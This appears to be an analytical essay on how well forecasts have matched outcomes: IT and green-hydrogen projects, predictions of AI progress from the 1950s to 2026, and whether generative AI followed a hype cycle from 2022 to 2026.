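Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a *Pareto* curve to the extreme cases. On this curve, the chance of exceeding a given multiple of the estimate is proportional to that multiple raised to the power −*α*. For IT, *α* was 0.92, so a project is about 53 percent as likely to exceed 20 times its estimate as to exceed ten times. When *α* is 1 or less, the curve has no finite average, so the average of past overruns is a poor guide to the next project. Actual budgets are finite, so the curve can't hold indefinitely.

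Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that IT projects may go wrong in this way because so many are custom-built and because of hasty decisions, though their data do not prove either cause. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* uses a computer simulation to show how a problem in one component can spread to others that depend on it, much as in McNerney and colleagues' model.

Complexity alone does not explain the ranking. Schmidt puts combined-cycle gas plants in the same complex category as nuclear plants, yet the Lowy Institute's *Why big projects fail* places fossil-fuel power stations near the reliable end of Flyvbjerg's list, with solar and wind power, electricity grids and roads. Builders have put up many gas plants, so they know roughly what the next one will cost. Reliable forecasts may depend as much on such experience as on a simple design.

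### Green hydrogen

Green hydrogen producers use renewable electricity to split water in an electrolyser. The electrolyser's stack of cells can be mass-produced, but engineers have to adapt much of the surrounding plant to the site.

Odenweller and Ueckerdt, in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, tracked 190 projects due to open in 2023. In 2021, developers had announced 4.3 GW of new capacity for 2023, but only 0.3 GW, or 7 percent, opened on time. Virtually none of that 0.3 GW came from the projects announced in 2021. Of the capacity announced in 2021, 86 percent was late and 14 percent had disappeared from the records.

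Customisation is only one possible cause. Odenweller and Ueckerdt also blame rising equipment and financing costs, a shortage of committed buyers, and slow subsidies and regulation. Many of the announcements were forecasts by promoters for projects that had no final investment decision, and projects at that stage almost never opened on time.

The record has not improved since. IT:U's *Hydrogen project evaluation* reports that developers completed 0.5 GW, or 4 percent, of the 12.5 GW they had announced a year earlier. Yet electrolysis capacity had grown by more than 50 percent a year over five years. A technology can therefore grow quickly and still fall far behind its promoters' schedules.

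### Where AI fits

AI depends on both software and physical equipment, and the two accounts classify some of its parts differently.

| Part of AI | Physical or information | Standardised and repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Information | Yes, every copy is identical |
| Chips | Physical | Yes, factories make them in large numbers |
| AI system built for one company | Information | Often not, because each company's data and procedures differ |
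| Data centres | Physical | Partly, with repeated equipment on different sites |
| Power supply | Physical | Yes for solar panels and batteries, mostly not for reactors |
| Robots | Both | The machines can be, but their surroundings vary |
| Laboratory work | Mostly physical | Routine tests are, new experiments usually are not |

The accounts differ most clearly on chips and company software. Chips are physical, but like solar panels, they are standard products with a long manufacturing process, so the record of reactors is a poor reason to expect slow progress in chips. Software that has to work with one company's old databases resembles the IT projects that sometimes cost several times their estimates. A general-purpose model that needs little adaptation would avoid much of that risk.

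Forecasts for data centres and their power supply could prove either reliable or too optimistic, depending on what is built. A developer who installs the same racks and gas turbines at each site can learn from earlier sites, but one who waits for a new type of reactor depends on a technology with one of the worst records for cost. For robots, the history of self-driving cars is a better guide than the price of the hardware, because the cars themselves were already standard products.

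The complexity of AI models, in McNerney and colleagues' sense, is harder to judge. Researchers can test many ideas cheaply on small models, which should speed up improvement. But a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and the largest training runs are too expensive to repeat often.

Forecasts of transformative AI usually require several of these parts to work together, so the slowest one may determine the date. Suppose computer work takes 40 percent of the time needed to develop a drug, and laboratory work and clinical trials take the rest. If AI did the computer work instantly, developing the drug would still take 60 percent as long as before. Better software could then save more time only by reducing the number of experiments or helping people run them faster.

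## Forecasts about AI before and after deep learning

Forecasters have been predicting dates for advances in AI since the 1950s, so readers can judge AI forecasts by their own record as well as by comparison with reactors or drugs. Until 2012, most of these forecasts concerned human-level AI, and nearly all of those whose dates have passed were too early. That year, a neural network built at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field soon turned to deep learning. Since then, forecasters have also predicted scores on standard tests, called *benchmarks*, and many of those predictions were too low.

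### What the founders predicted

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five predictions, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. The organisers thought that ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer.

In 1957 Herbert Simon, another founder of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics admired. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years later than Simon forecast. Simon also wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this sentence to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016) traces it to 1960. Read literally, the forecast was at least 46 years too early.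 Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon wrote in the same passage that people would keep their advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and in some kinds of problem solving.

In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would improve their own design and set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. His predicted date had slipped 16 years in eight years, about four times as fast as the expected date for fusion power has slipped.

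In November 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist in three to eight years. This is the most notorious forecast of the period, but Minsky may never have made it. He denied it at the time and later said that the reporter, Brad Darrach, had made it up. Darrach's article is unreliable. It describes the robot Shakey rolling about the moon for months, although the real robot could barely get down a straight corridor, and it calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky recalled that his actual estimate was four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that range dates from 1981. Even without the Life quotation, Minsky was too optimistic, since he wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of AI "within a generation".

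### How many researchers shared the hype

Most early AI papers give no timetable, according to Muehlhauser, and researchers who doubted rapid progress had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the Dartmouth workshop, was one of the doubters. He suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different kind of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had a simple function. That is a fair description of a neural network, and he warned that such a machine might be very difficult to invent. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a harsher critique in 1965, which Muehlhauser thinks was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

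Donald Michie's 1972 poll is the only survey of experts from before 2005 that Muehlhauser knows of. By Muehlhauser's reading, about 27 percent of the experts expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent later than that. Most of them did not share the founders' hype, but about 59 percent were still too optimistic, because no system had reached the level of an adult human by 2022, when the fifty years ended.

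In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the British government, which used his report to justify ending its support at all but two universities. American military funding fell at about the same time. Lighthill's report is hard to score as a forecast because he was judging what researchers had achieved so far. Histories often call these years the first "AI winter", but Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, describes roughly 1975 to 1985 as a boom because practical applications kept total funding up.

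In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States and Britain started programmes in response. When the project ended in 1992, its engineers had built fast machines for logical inference, but none that could converse as the planners had hoped. Computers that converse fluently became common only in the 2020s, about thirty years after the plan's deadline.

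Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about *expert systems*, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. One of them was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. In the collection of published forecasts he studied, only three, from two people, gave a date for human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn colleagues against exaggerating again.

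### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions made since 1950 of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34 percent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39 percent). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

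Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise improved forecasts of human-level AI. They point out that experts usually do well when they get quick feedback, which nobody making these forecasts had received. They also argue that it is much easier to predict how long steady work will take than when someone will have a new idea. Many forecasters expected AI once computers matched the brain's processing power, but few showed that no new ideas would be needed.

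This is a good reason to distrust any one expert's date, but weaker evidence that the next date will be wrong. If people say "twenty years" in every decade, the forecasts that fail will look just like the one that eventually succeeds. The sample was also narrow. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from a collection with the same origins as this one, and found that about 70 percent came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Armstrong also counted a survey as one prediction, at its median, so Michie's poll of dozens of researchers would carry no more weight than one person's forecast.

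### Dated forecasts since 2012

Researchers now ask panels of forecasters for exact numbers, which makes the forecasts much easier to score. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a contest in 2021 among professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind and scored its first year in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament for 169 specialists and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra graded her own forecasts for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

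The table lists these forecasts alongside public predictions by Elon Musk, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the Go programmer Rémi Coulom. MATH and FrontierMath are benchmarks of mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exams, Cybench of cybersecurity tasks, and SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench Pro of programming problems.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened | Direction |
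|---|---|---|---|
| Coulom, 2014 | A program would beat the best Go players in maybe ten years | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 | Too cautious (−8 years) |
| Hypermind, 2021 | 12.7% on MATH in June 2022 | 50.3% | Too cautious |
| Hypermind, 2021 | 57.1% on MMLU in June 2022 | About 68% | Too cautious |
| Hypermind, 2021 | 70.4% on images altered to fool the model | Somewhat lower | Too optimistic |
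| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters gave 2.3%, and experts 8.6%, to what happened | AI reached gold level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | Too cautious |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Not by the end of 2025 | Too optimistic (at least +1 year) |
| Survey on 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath | 40.7% | About right |
| Survey on 2025 | 62% on Cybench | 82% | Too cautious |
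| Survey on 2025 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | Too optimistic |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code in three to six months | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Too optimistic |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A detailed path for 2025 | About 65% of the forecast pace | Too optimistic |
| Expert panel, late 2025 | 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey | Too cautious (about −5 years) |
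| Cotra, January 2026 | Ten tasks of varying difficulty for 2026 | Milestones came 30–50% faster, as of August | Too cautious |

The chess and Go forecasts allow a fairly direct comparison between the periods, since both came from people who worked on game-playing programs. Simon's forecast for chess was 30 years too early, and Coulom's for Go was eight years too late.

### Where the panels went wrong

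When Steinhardt's contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9 percent. His forecasters expected a little over 50 percent in 2025, which he thought was surprisingly fast, but a model scored 50.3 percent in 2022. Its developers published the result on the day the question closed, so luck made the error for 2022 look larger. Hypermind's website also limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. Neither factor explains the error made by Samotsvety, a group with a strong record that Steinhardt had paid for a separate forecast. It faced no such limit, yet 50.3 percent was at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt responded to these errors by registering his own forecasts for the following year.

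The 2022 tournament had similar results. On four AI questions, including the Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and the experts 24.6 percent. The same advances in language models contributed to all four outcomes, so the errors are not independent. But the participants overestimated progress in two other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Individual participants were no more accurate overall than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

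In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the top score on LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33 percent. According to a comment on the article, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one. With a set this small, two more solved problems can overturn a forecast, so the result is weak evidence.

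Not all panels have been too cautious. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting website Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an analysis of 64 AI questions that found only weak and inconclusive evidence of bias, in the direction of predicting faster progress than occurred.

### Musk, Amodei and AI 2027

Amodei's forecast was wrong by months rather than decades. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Amodei had expected 90 percent by September 2025, so even inside a company that builds these models, his forecast was at least eight months early. The figure is Anthropic's own, and the share across the software industry could be much lower. Musk's forecast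 is harder to score because "smarter than any single human" has no agreed test, but no system in 2025 could match capable people across the full range of their work.

*AI 2027* has been scored in the most detail. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, estimates that the measurable quantities moved at about 65 percent of the forecast pace in 2025. For example, the forecast was for the top score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of the year, but it reached 74.5 percent. A simple average of all 15 numerical predictions gives 75 percent of the forecast pace. The group prefers the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which it considers less informative.

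Their estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research also fell behind their forecast. After a METR trial found that experienced programmers took longer to finish their work when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, the forecasters lowered their estimate for that period. Their estimate for late 2025 is now about what they had originally estimated for the start of the year. AI Futures Project (2026) replied to a reader that this arguably made the grade too harsh, since AI had improved a lot over the year but from a lower starting point.

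The scenario was also not quite its authors' best guess by the time it came out. Co-author Eli Lifland said on AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that its timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. At 65 percent of the forecast pace, the rise to superintelligence that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which would move that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

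### When researchers expect human-level AI

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences several times, asking when there will be an even chance that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports that the answer was around 2060 in both 2016 and 2022, but 2047 in 2023. The expected date moved about 13 years earlier in one year, whereas expected dates for fusion have moved later.

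But the researchers' answers depend heavily on the wording. When the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation, the median date was 2116, which is 69 years later than the median date for the question about tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates are hard to reconcile, and neither deserves much trust as a forecast.

Respondents have made better forecasts about specific tasks, although they still predicted some too early and others too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecasts from these surveys with the outcomes. Researchers expected AI to write simple programs, such as a sorting routine, in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but none could when the article was published.

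Forecasters on Metaculus have recently moved in the other direction. Their median date for "weakly general AI" was around 2027 for much of 2025, and August 2028 in July 2026. The question requires a single system to pass four tests, including a conversation test modelled on the Loebner Prize, a defunct chatbot contest. Part of the delay may therefore reflect doubt about when anyone will run the tests, as well as about what AI can do.

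### METR's trend and its ceiling

Forecasters can extend the trend in METR's time horizons. In March 2025 METR estimated that the 50 percent horizon was doubling about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, so the trend implied roughly three hours a year later. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although METR later corrected an error that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter.

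Extending the trend therefore gave a forecast that was too cautious, as it would have for DNA sequencing in 2007. Such forecasts may soon be impossible to score. In May 2026, METR warned on its page about the horizons of frontier models that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it could report only that Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. *AI 2027* calculated that progress at its scenario's speed would produce an 80 percent horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, which METR's tests can neither confirm nor refute.

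Other tests have also become too easy for the best models. When Epoch AI launched the hardest level of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared that level saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

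### Whether test scores come early and usefulness comes late

Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI models are becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. The table of forecasts seems to support him, since most benchmark forecasts underestimated progress, while Amodei overestimated how much code AI would write.

That comparison is flawed because different people made the two kinds of forecast. Hypermind's forecasters earned money by being accurate, whereas Amodei and Musk run companies that sell AI. The difference may therefore come from promoters' incentives and have nothing to do with benchmarks. Comparing both kinds of forecast from the same people would be a better test.

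| Forecasters | Benchmarks and well-defined tasks | Use and effects |
|---|---|---|
| 421 survey participants | Close on three of five, too cautious on Cybench and OSWorld | Revenue nearly twice the forecast, public concern less than a third of it |
| Cotra | Mathematics well ahead, games somewhat ahead | Organising events roughly on track or unclear |
| *AI 2027* authors | SWE-bench Verified well behind | Revenue slightly ahead, speed-up of AI research behind |

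The results are mixed for Patel's view. Revenue is the clearest evidence against it, while Cotra's results support it. She had given AI an 80 percent chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of 2026. In August she still could not tell whether any system could do it, although each part of the job looked easy. She had put the chance for a 100-guest wedding at 20 percent, and was sure that AI was still far from managing one. Meanwhile, several systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. Narayanan and Kapoor judged Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast good on technology and poor on social effects, which also fits Patel's view.

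One explanation is that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. Epoch AI notes that the tasks in RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, are clean and give quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. Planned Obsolescence adds that forecasters choose milestones partly because they are easy to specify, and that being easy to specify also makes them easier for AI.

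Flaws in a benchmark can also make progress look slower or faster than it is. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If no model could legitimately pass them, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 percent, below what both *AI 2027* and the survey participants had forecast. The audit also found that some of the problems had been in leading models' training data, which would raise their scores.

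Recent research in mathematics is the best evidence against these doubts. By August 2026, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra reports that software had checked them step by step. The agents could not have memorised these answers, because nobody had found them before. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with machine-checked proofs, but warned that the unchecked results could contain errors.

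This evidence shows that high scores in mathematics reflect real ability, but it supports much weaker conclusions about work whose answers are harder to check. Several people also told Cotra that AI agents could not explain their results well enough to write a publishable paper without help, so she considers her forecast about publication ambiguous.

### Forecasts that are still open

Most forecasts of human-level AI made since 2012 have not yet come due, and experts and company leaders disagree widely about when it will arrive. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims that superintelligence is imminent.

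| Forecaster | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | AGI | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | Even chance of an automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | Even chance of weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| 2022 tournament | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists (superforecasters 1%, experts 9%) | 2030 |
| Murphy and colleagues' panel | 60% chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 2040 |

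The earliest forecast date, early 2027, is also among the least likely to hold. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of powerful AI by then at about 6 percent. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* graded Aschenbrenner's major predictions in mid-2026 and found three on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to grade.

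In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. If mathematicians confirm that it settles the problem, the panel's mathematics forecast will have come true long before 2040.

Kokotajlo's forecast would be more informative about how useful AI is. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the arrival of an automated coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This depends on how useful the company finds AI in its own work, so a high test score would not be enough. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a later AI Futures Project update shortened the group's timelines slightly again. He gives an even chance of arrival by mid-2028, so a miss then would be only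 modest evidence against his forecast, but if there were still no automated coder by the mid-2030s, the evidence against it would be strong.

The arrival of an automated coder would not by itself show that AI had transformed the economy. The 2022 tournament also included questions, which resolve in 2030, about labour force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP from software and information services. If automated coders arrive by 2028 and those figures have barely changed two years later, that would be strong evidence that AI capabilities arrive early but take longer to affect the economy. If both figures change sharply, forecasters who expected decades of slow diffusion will have been too cautious.

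## Whether generative AI followed a hype cycle from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and made generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, familiar to the public. People now describe its history as a hype cycle that has already passed its peak. That description fits only if expectations peaked, fell for long enough to change what buyers and investors did, and then recovered because people found the products useful. A recovery based on new promises would be another peak. Most technologies on Gartner's old charts did not follow this pattern, so there was no strong reason to expect generative AI to follow it.

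The table's first row covers expectations, and the others cover use. The revenue figures are unaudited run rates, which scale up a recent period's sales, usually a month's, to a full year. They come from the companies or from press reports.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner's placement | Peak | Past the peak | Trough | Trough, with some applications on the slope |
| US firms using AI, old question | 3.7% (September) | 5.4% (February) | 9.7% (August) | – |
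| US firms using AI, new question | – | – | about 18% (December) | 22% (August) |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 100 million (November) | 300 million (December) | 800 million (October) | over 900 million (February) |
| OpenAI's run rate | $2 billion | $6 billion | over $20 billion | over $40 billion (August) |
| Anthropic's run rate | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | over $65 billion (July) |

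### What people expected

Gartner (2023) put generative AI at the peak of inflated expectations in August 2023 and expected it to bring "transformational benefit" in two to five years. A year later, Gartner (2024) judged that it had passed the peak, as businesses lost some of their excitement about the models and looked for profitable uses. In 2025 it was sliding into the trough of disillusionment, according to the Financial Times' *Generative AI’s rapid journey through the ‘hype cycle’*. Gartner (2026) expected AI to stay there throughout 2026.

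Gartner is more positive about particular products. Digital Today reported that none of the 30 technologies on Gartner's 2026 generative AI chart had reached the plateau, but that coding assistants and tools for making videos or summarising documents were on the slope. In *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026), Gartner's analysts expected assistants such as ChatGPT to reach the plateau "soon".

Companies had reason to be disappointed with generative AI. The average company spent about $1.9 million on it in 2024, but fewer than 30 percent of AI leaders thought their chief executives were satisfied with the results, according to BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025). Gartner (2024) predicted that companies would abandon 30 percent of generative AI projects after a trial by the end of 2025. Gartner's John-David Lovelock later told The National CIO Review that, by a colleague's count, 80 percent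 of projects had failed in 2025. Failed projects are not always abandoned, but the later figure suggests that even Gartner had expected too much.

Press coverage of AI became more negative in August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, more than two years after GPT-4. Users complained that it was colder than the model it replaced, and the software that chose between its fast and slow modes malfunctioned on the first day. OpenAI soon gave paying customers the old model back. Even so, GPT-5 was no worse than expected from METR's trend in time horizons. A week after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that investors were overexcited about AI. On 19 August, after news reports that 95 percent of companies' AI pilots had failed, Nvidia's shares fell by 3.5 percent and those of the software company Palantir by more than 9 percent.

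Investors recovered their confidence quickly. On 29 October Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion, although 54 percent of the fund managers in Bank of America's October survey thought AI shares were in a bubble. In February 2026 shares in software companies fell because investors feared that Anthropic's new tools would replace the companies' products, so the fall does not suggest disillusionment with AI.

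Sentiment had also fallen before August 2025. The Economist reported in 2024 that AI was losing hype, and in January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Several dips could therefore be called the trough, and none of them lasted long in the stock market.

### The claim that 95 percent of pilots failed

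*The GenAI Divide* (2025) concluded that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. For the report, researchers at NANDA, an MIT project on networks of AI agents, reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

| Share of organisations that | General-purpose chatbots | Tools for a specific task |
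|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Implemented them successfully | 40% | 5% |

The headline is based on the 5 percent in the last column, which is a share of all organisations, including those that never tried a specialised tool. Only 20 percent ran a pilot, so a quarter of the pilots succeeded, compared with four in five for general-purpose chatbots. The researchers counted a specialised tool as a success only if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a useful tool whose effects nobody had measured could count as a failure.

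The survey was small, and people who answer surveys at conferences are not a random sample of managers. NANDA also develops technology for the kind of connected, learning agents that the researchers recommended, so they had an interest in finding that existing tools fell short. Counting company projects also misses any benefit from personal chatbots, which workers at more than 90 percent of the companies said they used for their jobs, often without official approval.

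The study is therefore reasonable evidence that companies struggled to build their own tools, but poor evidence that generative AI was useless in 2025. Gartner (2025) had reported the same problem in March, when Lovelock said high failure rates in early trials were lowering expectations.

### Use and spending

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services. It then broadened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the share answering yes jumped from about 10 to about 18 percent. Most of that jump came from the new wording, so joining the two series would greatly exaggerate how fast AI spread. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share answering yes to the new question rose from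 18 to 22 percent in eight months.

The share of firms using AI grew by about 65 percent a year on the old question and about 35 percent a year on the new one, so growth may have slowed. The best evidence of a fall concerns large firms. In September 2025 Torsten Sløk, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, pointed out that the share of firms with more than 250 employees that used AI had dropped from about 14 to 12 percent over the summer. The drop was brief, and the share for all firms kept rising.

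Linden and Fenn put the end of the trough at 5 percent adoption and the start of the plateau at 30 percent. More than 5 percent of American firms were using AI by February 2024, so by these thresholds AI was already past the trough while Gartner still placed generative AI at the peak. Adoption is now 22 percent, still short of the plateau.

ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from 400 million in February 2025 to 800 million in October, so the poor reception of GPT-5 did not drive many people away. Growth then slowed, with OpenAI claiming 900 million in February 2026. Weekly users are a generous measure of use because someone who asks one question counts as much as someone who works with the program all day.

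Revenue is harder to dismiss, because customers have to pay. OpenAI's revenue run rate more than tripled during 2025 and Anthropic's grew about ninefold, while sentiment was supposedly in the trough. The latest figures are uncertain. On 13 August 2026, press reports put OpenAI's run rate above $40 billion, and on 29 September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. Growth that large in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the two reports may have counted different things.

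Gartner expects spending on generative AI models to more than double, from $13 billion in 2025 to $28 billion in 2026, according to a table in Business News This Week's *Gartner Forecasts Worldwide AI Platforms and Models Market to Grow 63 percent* (2026). It expects all AI spending to rise 49.5 percent to $2.7 trillion in 2026 (TechCentral.ie's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*), but that total includes data centres, chips and devices. Companies build data centres for demand they expect in the future, so much of this spending is better evidence of high expectations than of use.

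Some of the growth in use may not reflect demand. Gartner (2025) observed that generative AI features had become "ubiquitous" in software companies already owned, and that these features cost more. A company can end up paying for AI because its supplier added it to a product and raised the price.

### Effects on work and profits

The evidence of economic effects is much weaker than the evidence of use. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was 37 percent, no higher than a year earlier. A Gartner survey found that only 22 percent of organisations had successfully extended AI across several business units or put it first in how they work.

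Programmers were early and heavy users of AI, and METR tested whether it made them faster. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. They took 19 percent longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. The trial is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. It is weaker evidence about programmers in general, because AI is less useful to someone who already knows a project thoroughly.

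METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested instead that AI sped developers up. Developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, though neither result ruled out no effect. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many developers declined to take part or held back some of their tasks rather than work without AI.

Faster programming has not led to a matching increase in finished software. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. At the upper figure, programmers do more than twice as much coding for each release as before. Someone still has to review and test the code, and people may not want more programs than they already have. Early electric motors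 brought factories similarly limited gains.

Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than among their peers. A year earlier, they had put the gap at 13 percent. They found no widespread displacement. AI's effect on young workers is also hard to separate from the effects of higher interest rates and earlier overhiring in technology companies.

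*Firm Data on AI* (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, a modest gain far below what transformative AI would bring.

### Two readings of the same four years

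On one reading, generative AI went through its trough in 2025 and has been recovering since. Alexey Sidoryuk, an adviser to a Russian financial technology association, said in RBC's *Эксперты описали «яму разочарования» и точку невозврата в развитии ИИ* in February 2026 that the trough came at the end of 2025. He thought that use was now reaching a stable plateau because companies had learned where AI helps and had begun to measure returns. The reports of failed projects support his view, as does the success of coding assistants, which fits Linden and Fenn's description of recovery through better products.

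Gartner disagrees with him about the date. It still placed generative AI in the trough in 2026, and in September its analysts Daryl Plummer and Kristin Moyer considered neither AI nor its main developers mature enough for corporate use, according to ServerNews' *Gartner* (2026). Another guest on Sidoryuk's programme, the AI researcher Alexander Panov, thought the decline had only just begun. The model is hard to use for prediction if people who accept it cannot agree whether the trough is over.

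On the other reading, there was no trough in 2025. Use and revenue kept growing, share prices recovered within weeks, and the leading companies raised more money than ever. The hype cycle tracks expectations, which can fall while use rises, but the model is interesting mainly because it connects the two. In the model, vendors merge or close during the trough because customers lose interest. Lovelock himself called the combination of falling expectations and rising investment a "paradox" in March 2025, and expected it to last through 2026.

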